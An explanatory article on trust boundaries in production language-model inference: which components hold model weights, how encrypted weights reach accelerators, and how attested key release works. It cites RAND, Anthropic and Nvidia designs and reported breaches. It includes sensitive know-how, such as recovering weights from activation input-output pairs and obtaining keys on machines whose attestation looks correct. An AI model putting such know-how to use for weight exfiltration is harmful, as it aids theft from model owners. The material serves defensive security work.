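# Trust boundaries in production language model inference: which components hold the model weights

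## What happens to a request, and what counts as a trust boundary?

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts text well, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. In production inference, a company offers this as a service, and very many people send requests to machines in its own data centres or someone else's.

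Anyone who has the weights in readable form can run the model without the owner's permission, without paying the owner's prices and without the owner's safety filters. In a report on securing model weights, the American policy research organisation RAND (2024) compared the cost of training GPT-4, reportedly $78 million, with the cost of running a model of that kind, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the architecture (the layout of the calculation), and RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

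The owner of a commercial model has to keep the weights secret while using them for every request. Each request passes through many components, some of which need the weights and some of which handle only text. Where the owner can put trust boundaries between these components depends on what each one does.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer's program sends a 750-word question to a model with one trillion weights, an ordinary size for a large model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts today's largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 1 terabyte (TB). The order of the steps below varies between companies, but most services have all of them in some form.

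The customer's machine sends the request as structured text containing the question, the name of the model, settings such as the maximum length of the answer, and an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. Encryption protects the request as it crosses the internet. A gateway at the edge of the provider's network decrypts it, checks the key, looks up the account's limits and credit, and opens a billing record. The gateway therefore handles account data and, in most designs, the question in plain text.

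Safety filters come next. These are often smaller models that score the text, for instance on how likely it is that the customer wants help with a weapon. They have their own weights, which are a separate secret from the main model's. A router then picks one of the provider's many copies of the main model, based on the model's name, how busy each copy is, and sometimes a fingerprint of the prompt's opening words, because a copy that has just processed the same opening can skip some of the work.

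The tokenizer converts the question from text into tokens, using a fixed list of perhaps 150,000 words, word fragments and symbols, each with its own number. RAND's rule of thumb is that three words make about four tokens, so the question becomes 1,000 tokens, or 4 kilobytes of integers. The tokenizer is a lookup program that needs only this list from the model.

The token numbers go to the model server, a program such as the open-source vLLM that directs the accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic (such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium). Inside the model server, a batch scheduler queues requests from different customers and groups them. Grouping is efficient because much of the time is spent reading weights from memory, and a single read can serve dozens of customers in little more time than it takes to serve one. It also means that different customers' requests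 go through the same chips at the same time.

The weights sit in the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A single accelerator has too little HBM to hold a terabyte of weights, so several accelerators each hold part of the model. Each token number selects a row of weights, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the token. The model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the lists by its own tables of weights and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, last only until the next calculation overwrites them.

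A layer also has to relate each token to the tokens before it. To do this, it computes two more lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, which the server stores in the KV cache because every later token will need them. These keys and values are derived from one customer's conversation and can reveal much of it, so the cache needs the same care as the text.

The first pass through the layers, called prefill, takes all 1,000 tokens of the question together. At the top of the stack come the logits, one score for every entry in the token list, where a high score marks a likely next token. The server converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Then decode begins: the new token goes through all the layers, produces a fresh set of logits and another token, and so on until the answer is complete. An answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 trips through the model. (Many large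 models use only some of their weights for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all the weights have to be at hand.)

The return path is shorter. A detokenizer converts the model's output from numbers to text, and another filter may check the answer as it is generated. The gateway streams the answer to the customer, and the billing system records 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. A logging system may keep the prompt and answer for some time so that staff can investigate faults and abuse.

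The sizes in the table are calculated for a hypothetical model with 100 layers, activations of 16,000 numbers per token, and a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each per token in every layer. Each weight takes one byte, each token ID takes four bytes, and each logit or number in an activation, key or value takes two bytes.

| Data | Size | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 TB | Until the owner replaces the model, often months |
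| Question, as 1,000 token numbers | 4 kB | The length of the request, or longer in logs |
| Activations | 32 kB per token at each layer | A fraction of a second |
| KV cache | 0.4 MB per token, about 0.6 GB for the whole exchange | Seconds to hours |
| Logits | 300 kB per output token | Until the server has picked the token |
| Answer, as text | About 2 kB | As long as the customer or the logs keep it |

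Real designs differ, and some shrink the KV cache several times over. No such change would close the gap between the two ends of the table, where the weights are about 500 million times the size of the answer. RAND considers the weights' size an advantage for defenders because it makes copying easier to notice and prevent.

### The parties and their secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic name three parties to an inference computation. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from the other two. The data owner, the person or company that sends the prompt, wants to keep prompts and answers secret from the other two. The service provider, or operator, runs the machines and wants to host the service while assuring the other two that it cannot see their secrets. This makes commercial sense, because an operator that cannot read a customer's model bears less responsibility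 when somebody breaks in.

Other tenants and the chip maker also matter for the weights. Other tenants are customers who share the operator's machines. They want their prompts and models hidden from each other, and to the model owner they are strangers running unknown code on the same machines. The chip maker takes no part in individual requests, but everyone depends on its hardware and its secret signing keys. It has to keep those keys from all the other parties, because anyone who held one could make a fake machine look genuine.

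One company can fill several of these roles. Google trains its Gemini models, designs the TPU and runs its own data centres, whereas a smaller developer may rent everything except the model. A model owner also has staff, some of whom could be bribed or threatened. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner has no direct access to them.

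### What the line means

A trust boundary is a line between two sides where one side need not rely on the other's good behaviour to keep a particular secret safe. Where it lies depends on the secret. If a gateway has no route to the weights, a trust boundary for the weights can run between the gateway and the model server, and a criminal who controls the gateway still does not get the model. There is no boundary at that point for the customer's prompts, because the gateway reads every one of them.

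A firewall or a separate network does not make a trust boundary by itself. A router might sit on its own network segment and have no weights on its disk, but still hold credentials that let it start new model servers. An intruder on that router could start a server with code that copies the weights out. This risk comes from the control plane, the systems that decide what code runs where and with which permissions, as distinct from those that carry requests.

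Plaintext weights are weights that a person can copy and run without a key. A weight holder is any component whose memory or disk contains all or part of the plaintext weights. Indirect weight access is the power to obtain plaintext weights without normally holding them, for example by releasing a decryption key or choosing the code that a weight holder runs. A token-only component handles prompts, tokens or answers and has neither the weights nor indirect access to them. A group of US senators drew a similar distinction in a letter to nine AI companies in April 2026. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), their questions included how many Chinese nationals on the payroll had "direct or indirect privileged access to weights or weight-adjacent assets".

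The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" here means only that the claim depends on the component. For the claim that no other tenant can read the weights, the base includes the software that separates tenants on a machine, the firmware underneath that software, and the chip. Engineers try to keep the base small because a single mistake in any part of it can be enough to break the claim.

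Encrypting the weights on disk and on the network only partly shrinks the trusted computing base, because the chip has to compute with the unencrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it still too immature for inference at this scale and speed. Hardware can instead provide a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a machine designed so that even the machine's operating system and operator cannot read what is inside. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which code and configuration the machine is running. The owner can then encrypt the weights and have a key management service release the key only to a machine whose statement matches the approved code. How much this shrinks the trusted computing base depends on details of the chips and of the software inside the TEE.

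Whether a boundary is strong enough also depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs (OC1), and an SL2 system can probably stop most professional but opportunistic attackers (OC2). SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees (OC3). SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies (OC4), of the kind that the most capable countries can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations to which those countries give top priority (OC5), though RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the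 top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Why weights in service are hard to protect

A bank can protect the key it uses to sign transactions in two ways that are not available to a model's owner today. It can keep the key in a sealed device that signs on request and never releases the key, and it can revoke and replace the key if a thief gets it anyway. RAND recommends developing a comparable device for machine learning, which implies that it knew of none fit for the purpose. Nobody can revoke a set of weights, so a stolen copy works for as long as someone runs it, and the model's built-in safety training is a weak obstacle. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), writing jointly with the House select committee on China about a model whose developer had published the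 weights, estimated that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

Deployment makes the weights easier to steal in several ways. They stay the same from the model's release to its replacement, so a thief can take them in small pieces over weeks and assemble them later. A popular model also needs many copies to meet demand, and a thief can target the least protected one. All these copies stay in memory day and night because customers expect an answer to begin almost at once, and loading a terabyte of weights would take too long. Finally, the machines that hold the weights process requests from anybody with an account, so an attacker can send data to the model through the service itself.

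RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for weights to sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, "except for production use". RAND says that high availability online puts "challenging constraints" on isolation, and that more research is needed before anyone can serve a public model at SL5.

In November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source model server, to run code on an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that sells access to models (The Block, *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach*, 2026). The attacker downloaded account details of about 100 users and could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. NEAR AI explained that confidential computing keeps out the operator and the host but does not protect against a flaw in the software inside the environment. The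 Block mentions no theft of weights, but a model server has to load the weights or direct the chips that contain them, so code running with its permissions is well placed to try to steal them.

### The public record on theft

Despite this exposure, very few models are publicly known to have been stolen. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked irretrievably. It cited press reports on Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaked through people the developer had given copies to, not through a break-in at a public inference service.

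On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and how they defend against such attempts. Khanna argued that a single theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters dispatch in French translation, notes that few cases of stolen weights have come to light. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

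American companies often report distillation, in which a rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Alper names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese firms that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused of it. The joint report in which the House Homeland Security Committee took part, dated 20 November 2026, says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. A rival can imitate a model this way without crossing a trust boundary around its weights. Politicians sometimes describe both distillation and copying weights without permission as theft, but figures for one can't be used to estimate the other.

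It is hard to say how reassuring the short list is, because a lack of known thefts by states is about what we would expect whether there had been none or several well-executed ones. Security officials told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Disclosure is uncertain too. In their April letters, as summarised by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the senators asked the companies whether they even had policies for notifying the government of threats they detect.

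Criminal break-ins come to light more readily, and two in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, are close to the subject. In the first, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. The company said that for a limited set of accounts the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Bloomberg, in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). In the second, intruders went from an outside cloud provider to Fireworks' development machines and ran their own workload there (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). Inc. Russia's summary of the company's 9 November statement lists model weights among the compromised data, which goes further than the wording Bloomberg quotes.

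If any weights were taken, they were probably customers' adapted versions of openly published models. That would be a real loss to those customers, but much less serious than the theft of a frontier model. According to these accounts, the intruders used staff credentials in one breach and a supplier's machines in the other, rather than the path that a customer's request takes.

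## Which components must hold the weights, and which see only tokens?

An intruder who takes over a component can copy weights directly from it only if the component holds them. In principle, very few components need to, because inference uses the weights only for multiplication. If the activations for a prompt form a table E, with one row per token, and a layer's weights form a table W, the accelerator computes the matrix product EW. Every number in EW is a sum of activations, each multiplied by a weight, so a machine needs W in some usable form to compute it. The rest of the chain works on text, token numbers or the results of the products. A machine can check an API key, queue a request or draw a token from a list of scores without ever holding any weights.

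Looking up a token's row in the model's first table also uses weights, although it requires no arithmetic. The lookup is mathematically equivalent to multiplying a row containing a single one and otherwise zeros by the table. Many models also rescale activations between steps with a short list of learned factors, which engineers can usually fold into the next weight table.

The argument depends on what "usable" means. If an accelerator could multiply by weights it could not read, it would not have to be a weight holder.

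### Multiplying by weights that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption makes this possible in theory. It encrypts numbers so that adding or multiplying the encrypted versions gives the encrypted sum or product. Most work applying it to language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of approximate numbers into one ciphertext. Each multiplication uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, and a slow operation called bootstrapping restores it. CKKS has no division or exponentials, so programmers approximate them with polynomials.

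Most of these systems encrypt the prompt but leave the weights in plaintext on the server that runs the model. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the customer encrypts the prompt and the server holds plaintext weights, which the paper treats as public. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the weights from the customer, but its server also holds them in plaintext. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) describes encrypted prompts and plaintext weights as the usual arrangement for private language model inference.

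An owner could encrypt the weights as well. *HE-MAN* (2023), an early system for smaller neural networks, lets a cloud server receive the model in encrypted form. This takes more computing time because the server then has to multiply two ciphertexts together, an operation that requires substantially more computation than other homomorphic operations, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). Ordinary schemes also need everything in a calculation to be encrypted under the same key. The key that decrypts the answer would therefore decrypt the weights too, so the owner would have to decrypt every answer on its own machine.

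The idea is too slow for now, even in the easier case of plaintext weights. The published tests use Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as the trillion-weight example. Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100, 25.3 seconds on eight, and a best time of 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs of another type. These times are for prefill alone. For decode, Yu and colleagues report just under 100 seconds per output token on a GPU, so a 500-token answer would take nearly 14 hours.

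An H100 can read all 16 gigabytes of the same model's unencrypted weights from memory in about 5 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to generate one unencrypted token. Encrypted inference is therefore around 20,000 times slower. That is in line with *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which puts the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times. The fastest encrypted prefill time on a single GPU fell about fourfold between September and November 2026, though the two systems use different algorithms. Several more improvements of that size would still leave encrypted inference far too slow for a commercial service, and encrypting the weights would make it slower still.

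Scrambling the weights takes less computation. A trusted execution environment applies a secret transformation to them, an ordinary GPU outside it does the multiplication with the scrambled version, and the environment removes the effect of the scrambling from the result. *Amulet* (2025), designed for models that run on customers' own devices, reports response times at most 4.8 times those of an unprotected GPU and offers a proof that the scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals. If such a scheme worked in a data centre, it would be an exception to the rule that the hardware doing the multiplication needs plaintext weights.

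Similar schemes have a poor record, however. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) calls existing methods largely ad hoc and demonstrates a weakness that earlier ones share. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports flaws in a related group. Until one of these designs has withstood several years of attacks, a cautious owner should treat a GPU that stores scrambled weights as a weight holder.

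### Three tests and fourteen components

Three questions sort the components of an inference service:

- Does it hold plaintext weights now? Engineers can answer this by checking its memory, its disks and any storage it can read.
- Does its task require them? This depends on the mathematics of the task and is the same for every company.
- Does it have indirect weight access? This is mostly a matter of permissions, but a component also has indirect access if it sees enough intermediate numbers to calculate the weights.

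The table applies the tests to a typical service. Anthropic's published design, described below, supports the answers for encrypted weight storage, the key management service and the build system. The other answers are inferences from each component's job, and a particular company's system may differ.

| Component | Holds plaintext weights now? | Task requires them? | Indirect weight access? |
|---|---|---|---|
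| Gateway | No | No | No, unless its credentials also work on internal systems |
| Billing | No | No | No |
| Router | No | No | Only if it can start or change model servers |
| Tokenizer | Sometimes, if it runs inside the model server | No | Yes, if it shares a process with the weights |
| Batch scheduler | Sometimes, for the same reason | No | Usually, because it runs with the model server's permissions |
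| Model server process | Often, at least while loading | No, if a separate loader and workers do the rest | Yes, because it tells the accelerators what to run |
| Accelerator worker | Yes | Yes | Already a holder |
| Sampler | Usually, because it runs on the accelerator | No | Yes, while it stays there |
| KV cache store | No, if it is on separate machines | No | No, if it can only send and receive cache entries |
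| Logging | No, unless it collects crash dumps | No | Only if it can read a weight holder's memory or disk |
| Weight storage | Yes, if the files are unencrypted | No, because encrypted files will do | Only if it can also get the key |
| Key management service | No | No | Yes, because it releases the key |
| Orchestrator | No | No | Yes, because it starts programs on machines with weights |
| Build system | No | No | Yes, because weight holders run the code it produces |

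Here the accelerator worker means the chip together with the program that feeds it, and the orchestrator is the software that assigns programs to machines. Only the accelerator worker needs the weights to do its task. Billing is the only component with an unqualified "no" in every column, assuming sensible permissions. Several of the conditions are easy to overlook. For example, many programs save their memory to disk when they crash, and a logging system that collects such a file from a model server may receive weights along with the error message.

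An attacker who controlled the key management service, the orchestrator or the build system could have a good chance of getting the whole model, but an audit that searched only for weight files would not flag any of them.

### Anthropic's two servers

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post that accompanied its white paper with Pattern Labs, describes a simple version of the split for Claude. User data must be readable on two servers. The API server converts the prompt into tokens and handles most of the request's logic, and the inference server runs the model on accelerators. Only the inference server receives the weights.

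The API server therefore sees only tokens, provided that it has no permissions over the inference server. Not all of the inference server necessarily has to hold the weights either. Anthropic was working on a design that splits the inference server further by running a small program called a loader in its own virtual machine. The loader decrypts weights and requests, sends them to the accelerator, and encrypts the results before returning them. Everything else on the inference server is untrusted, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. The loader looks like an accelerator to that untrusted software, and it works without information about the model's architecture.

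The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which checks that several engineers have reviewed the code. Without this rule, the untrusted side could submit a program that copied the weights into its output. A separate key server checks whether the loader's environment is trustworthy enough to receive the decryption keys.

Anthropic claims that if the loader runs correctly, confidentiality holds whatever the rest of the system does. The build server and the key server must be exceptions, since a compromised build server could sign a program that leaks the weights and a compromised key server could send the keys to the wrong machine. The design also relies on cloud companies to secure their data centres and the software that separates virtual machines. Anthropic describes the design as a sketch of early research. Its post is good evidence of how it divides the work between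 components, but weaker evidence of what was running in production.

### Moving the weight-free steps to another machine

Sampling, softmax and attention scoring use no weights. Sampling needs only the logits. Softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to one. Attention scoring compares a token's query (a list of numbers that the layer computes alongside the key and the value) with the keys of that token and those before it. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these steps can run apart from the weight tables. It presents Talaria, a system designed mainly to hide prompts and answers from the company that runs the model.

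The provider's ordinary GPU does every multiplication by a weight table inside the layers. A confidential virtual machine, which is a trusted execution environment the size of a whole virtual machine, does the normalization, attention scoring, softmax and sampling, and stores the KV cache. The customer checks the virtual machine's code by attestation before sending a prompt to it. The activations still have to travel to the GPU for each multiplication, and they would reveal the prompt, so the virtual machine masks them:

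1. During setup, the virtual machine sends the GPU a public table of random numbers, B. The GPU multiplies it by the weights and returns BW, which the virtual machine keeps.
2. For each new step, the virtual machine makes a fresh secret table P and computes the mask PB.
3. It adds the mask to the activations and sends E + PB to the GPU.
4. The GPU multiplies this by the weights and returns EW + PBW.
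5. The virtual machine computes PBW from its own P and the stored BW, subtracts it, and is left with EW.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, answers with Talaria were identical to those of the unmodified model. They also tried to reconstruct prompts from the data that the GPU receives, and recovered about 97.6% of the prompt tokens without protection and 1.3% with Talaria. The overhead comes partly from lost batching, since each customer's request has to run in its own virtual machine. Talaria also creates a lot of traffic, because a typical layer would need about four exchanges with the GPU, or some 400 per output token in a model with 100 layers.

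The virtual machine doesn't need the weight tables, but it sees both E and EW, the input and output of the same multiplication, and anyone with enough such pairs can solve for W. If each row of E has 16,000 numbers, 16,000 sufficiently different tokens would be enough in principle, or about 16 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Rounding errors would raise the number. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Their protection for the weights therefore depends on keeping the customer from looking inside a virtual machine that is working on the customer's behalf. The provider does this by choosing the code that runs there and leaving out any tools that could read the intermediate numbers.

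Storing BW protects the weights less than the paper suggests. Huang and colleagues give B fewer rows than W has, so infinitely many weight tables are consistent with BW, and nobody can identify the true one from BW alone. But a close copy may be enough for a thief. If B had 99% as many rows as W, a customer who obtained BW could reconstruct all but about 1% of W, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and the resulting model might work quite well. Giving B fewer rows would protect the weights better but expose more of the prompt, because the mask would leave more combinations of the activations uncovered. The paper describes this trade-off.

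A smaller leak occurs at the start of the model. Talaria's pseudocode converts tokens into activations inside the virtual machine, which would therefore need the model's first weight table. In the trillion-weight example, that table has 150,000 rows of 16,000 numbers, or 2.4 billion weights. That is about a quarter of 1% of the model, but the virtual machine still counts as a weight holder if the first test is applied strictly.

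Huang and colleagues assume that the provider and customer both follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. They exclude physical attacks, supply-chain tampering and leaks through side channels such as timing. They also assume that the provider owns the model and keeps its weights in plaintext on an unprotected GPU. A model owner who rents GPUs from a cloud company it distrusts would therefore gain nothing from this arrangement.

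### Giving the customer some of the layers

Split inference places part of the model on the customer's machine. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, divided the 32 layers of the openly published Mistral 7B between a consumer graphics card and a rented cloud GPU. The consumer card held the first two layers, the last two, and the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. The cloud GPU held the other 28 layers. Only activations crossed the network, about 8 kilobytes per token each way, and the system produced roughly 9 tokens a second over an ordinary internet connection.

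The aim was again to protect the prompt, with limited success. A simple attack on the activations recovered about 59% of the tokens when two layers ran locally before the split, and about 35% when eight did. The test set had only 221 samples, and results varied by around 10 percentage points between runs. Cunningham expects a better attacker to recover more.

Split inference is a poor fit for a proprietary model because it extends the trust boundary to every customer. Each customer holds some of the model's layers, and the only way to improve the customer's privacy is to hand over more. The design also assumes that the cloud does not have the customer's layers, so a customer with an openly published model has to retrain those layers privately. It suits users such as a hospital that runs an adapted open model on rented hardware.

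### Safety classifiers and probes

A safety classifier that reads the text of prompts and answers doesn't need the main model's weights, so it can run on a separate machine that sees only tokens. But that machine holds the classifier's own weights, which deserve some protection because a thief could privately test thousands of harmful prompts against a stolen classifier and send only those it missed to the production system. The owner therefore has to apply the three tests separately to each set of weights.

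Anthropic says it may one day require a classifier's signature before the loader will run a request. The classifier could then decide whether the main model runs, but signing requests would not by itself let it read the main model's weights.

A probe is a much smaller detector that reads the main model's activations instead of the text. It may be a single list of learned numbers, one for each number in the activation. In practice it has to run beside the main model, because activations are too large to send elsewhere efficiently. In the example, one layer produces 32 kilobytes of activations per token, or 48 megabytes for a 1,500-token exchange, compared with 6 kilobytes for the token numbers. Exporting activations would also add to the risk described for Talaria if the exported data included the inputs and outputs of the same weight table. It is better to run the probe on the accelerator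 and send out only its score. But the probe's code then runs next to the weights, so even an urgent update to a safety filter needs the same review as any other code there.

### Necessity and habit

The accelerator must hold the weights. Whatever decrypts them on their way to the accelerator must also hold them briefly, unless the chip can do this itself. Most of the other components in the table hold the weights for convenience. The main process of a model server often reads the weight file because the same program does everything else. A machine may keep an unencrypted copy on its local disk so that it can restart quickly. The tokenizer, which parses untrusted input, may share a process with the weights because the software came packaged that way.

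Anthropic's loader is an example of how far an owner can go in reducing the number of components that hold the weights. The server software that changes most often no longer has access to them, and the accelerator still does the same calculation. This requires extra engineering and a small program that has to be correct.

The usual practice of running the sampler on the accelerator is worth keeping, even though the sampler could run on a machine without weights. The accelerator would then have to send that machine 300 kilobytes of logits for every output token, or 150 megabytes for a 500-token answer of about 2 kilobytes. Attackers can also use logits to recover part of a model's weights. With the sampler on the accelerator, a little more code runs beside the weights, but only the chosen token has to leave.

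## How do encrypted weights reach the accelerator, and who can release the key?

The accelerator has to hold plaintext weights, but the owner can keep them encrypted almost everywhere else. The usual plan is to encrypt the weights after training and send only the encrypted file to the machines that serve the model. A thief who copies that file also needs the key, so the owner has to guard a 32-byte key and the rules about who may use it instead of a one-terabyte file. However, plaintext copies can still appear on the way to the accelerator, and some last much longer than needed.

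### From checkpoint to chip

Training ends with a checkpoint, a set of files that contain the finished weights. These files are in plaintext unless training ran inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Other copies usually exist, such as backups, earlier checkpoints, and versions converted to a more compact number format for serving, and encrypting one copy does not protect the others. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the plaintext files as soon as the encrypted version exists, or doing the training and encryption inside a TEE. Destroying the files is awkward for an owner who still wants to train or study the model.

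The encrypted file goes into object storage, a cloud service for large files. When a serving machine starts, it downloads the file, often keeps a copy on its own disk, and reads it into host memory, the memory attached to its main processor. The weights then move into HBM over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the accelerator.

Some machines keep a plaintext copy of the weights on disk for quick restarts, and that copy can stay there for as long as the machine is in service. The disk can hold ciphertext instead, which the machine decrypts at every restart. A processor core with built-in encryption instructions can decrypt several gigabytes a second, so a few dozen cores could decrypt a terabyte in well under a minute if the disks could read the data fast enough.

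Host memory is harder to clear. A simple loader reads the whole file into it, and operating systems don't usually erase memory as soon as a program frees it. The operating system can also write some of the contents to disk in a crash dump or when memory runs short. A more careful loader decrypts a small piece, sends it to the accelerator, and overwrites the buffer before starting on the next piece. This leaves no weights in host memory after loading, but an intruder who had access throughout the process could have copied every piece.

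Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three loading methods that are meant to stop the host's operating system from reading the weights:

- **Bridged:** a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and sends them unencrypted to an accelerator that only the TEE can use. The paper warns that this approach is "not airtight".
- **Two TEEs:** the processor's TEE decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key that it shares with the accelerator, and sends them to a second TEE on the accelerator.
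- **Single TEE:** only the accelerator can obtain the key. The host passes along ciphertext that it cannot read.

| Place | Ordinary loading | Bridged | Two TEEs | Single TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local disk | Often plaintext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Host memory | Plaintext | Plaintext, inside the TEE | Plaintext, inside the TEE | Ciphertext |
| PCIe | Plaintext | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
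| HBM | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext |

The single-TEE method leaves the fewest copies, but neither of the commercial systems described below uses it. Nvidia's confidential GPUs normally work alongside a TEE on the CPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of these GPUs, found that the GPUs encrypt bulk data but leave some of the accompanying control information unencrypted.

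### Envelope encryption

Engineers usually encrypt a large file using envelope encryption, which involves two keys. The owner generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it. A key management service (KMS) then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a key-encryption key that never leaves the KMS. The owner stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights and erases the unwrapped one. To load the model, a machine sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, which unwraps it.

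The KMS therefore handles 32 bytes instead of a terabyte, and the owner can change who may load the model without re-encrypting it. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, decryption then depends on permission from the KMS rather than on knowing the key. A thief can therefore try to obtain that permission instead of the key.

Once a machine has the unwrapped data key, the KMS no longer controls it. Anyone who reads the key from the machine's memory can decrypt any copy of the weights encrypted with it, and a 32-byte key is far easier to smuggle out than the weights.

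### Attested key release

A password would be a weak condition for releasing the data key, because an intruder on the serving machine could use the machine's password too. With attested key release, the machine has to show that it is running approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version works roughly as follows:

1. As the machine or TEE starts, the hardware computes measurements, which are short fingerprints (hashes) of the software.
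2. The software in the TEE creates a one-time pair of keys. The private key stays inside.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurements and the public key.
4. The TEE sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
5. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved values in its policy.
6. If they match, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the machine's public key, and sends it back.
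7. The TEE uses its private key to recover the data key, and then decrypts the weights.

The untrusted host may carry all these messages. If the public key were not inside the signed attestation, the host could substitute its own key and read the reply. Resending an old attestation would not help the host either, because only the original TEE has the matching private key. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds a nonce, a fresh random number that the machine must include in its evidence, so that it cannot present evidence collected before its configuration changed.

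Attestation provides little information about what has happened to a machine since it started. According to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Attestable AMIs*, an instance's measurements reflect its initial boot state, and lasting software changes alter them only after a restart. An intruder who exploits a flaw in running software could therefore request the key from a machine whose measurements still look correct.

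### Two commercial systems

AWS builds attested release into its KMS. The key's owner writes a condition into the key's policy, and if the attestation meets it, the KMS returns the data key encrypted to the public key in the attestation. A sample policy from AWS lets one named role decrypt, and only from an enclave (a small TEE) whose software image has a particular hash. In September 2025, AWS added attestation for whole virtual machines (AWS, 2025). Customers could already configure a machine to shut out their own administrators, but they could not verify that a particular machine had that configuration. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a third-party write-up of a conference talk, describes AWS engineers packaging a language model application and protecting it with envelope encryption and a policy based on measurements.

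Nvidia publishes a guide, last updated in June 2026, for developers who want to run a proprietary model on a customer's machines. According to its *Introduction*, the model arrives fully encrypted, and the customer's prompts stay on machines the customer controls. The developer builds a virtual machine image that contains the model server and little else, with remote login disabled. The encrypted weights can be included in the image, kept on encrypted storage, or downloaded after the machine starts.

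At startup, the virtual machine collects evidence about the processor and the GPU. In the version that Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes, one product from the security company Fortanix handles the attestation and another stores and releases the keys. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory. Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* permits temporary readable files only in the virtual machine's confidential storage and requires that they be removed at shutdown.

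Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists checks to run on the finished system. For example, the virtual machine must fail to obtain the key if somebody alters its disk image, changes its number of processors, or leaves the GPU out of confidential mode. Nvidia validated the Fortanix version on servers that each have eight GPUs and a total of about 0.8 terabytes of GPU memory, so the one-terabyte model in the earlier example would not fit on one server. The developer is still responsible for securing the contents of the virtual machine.

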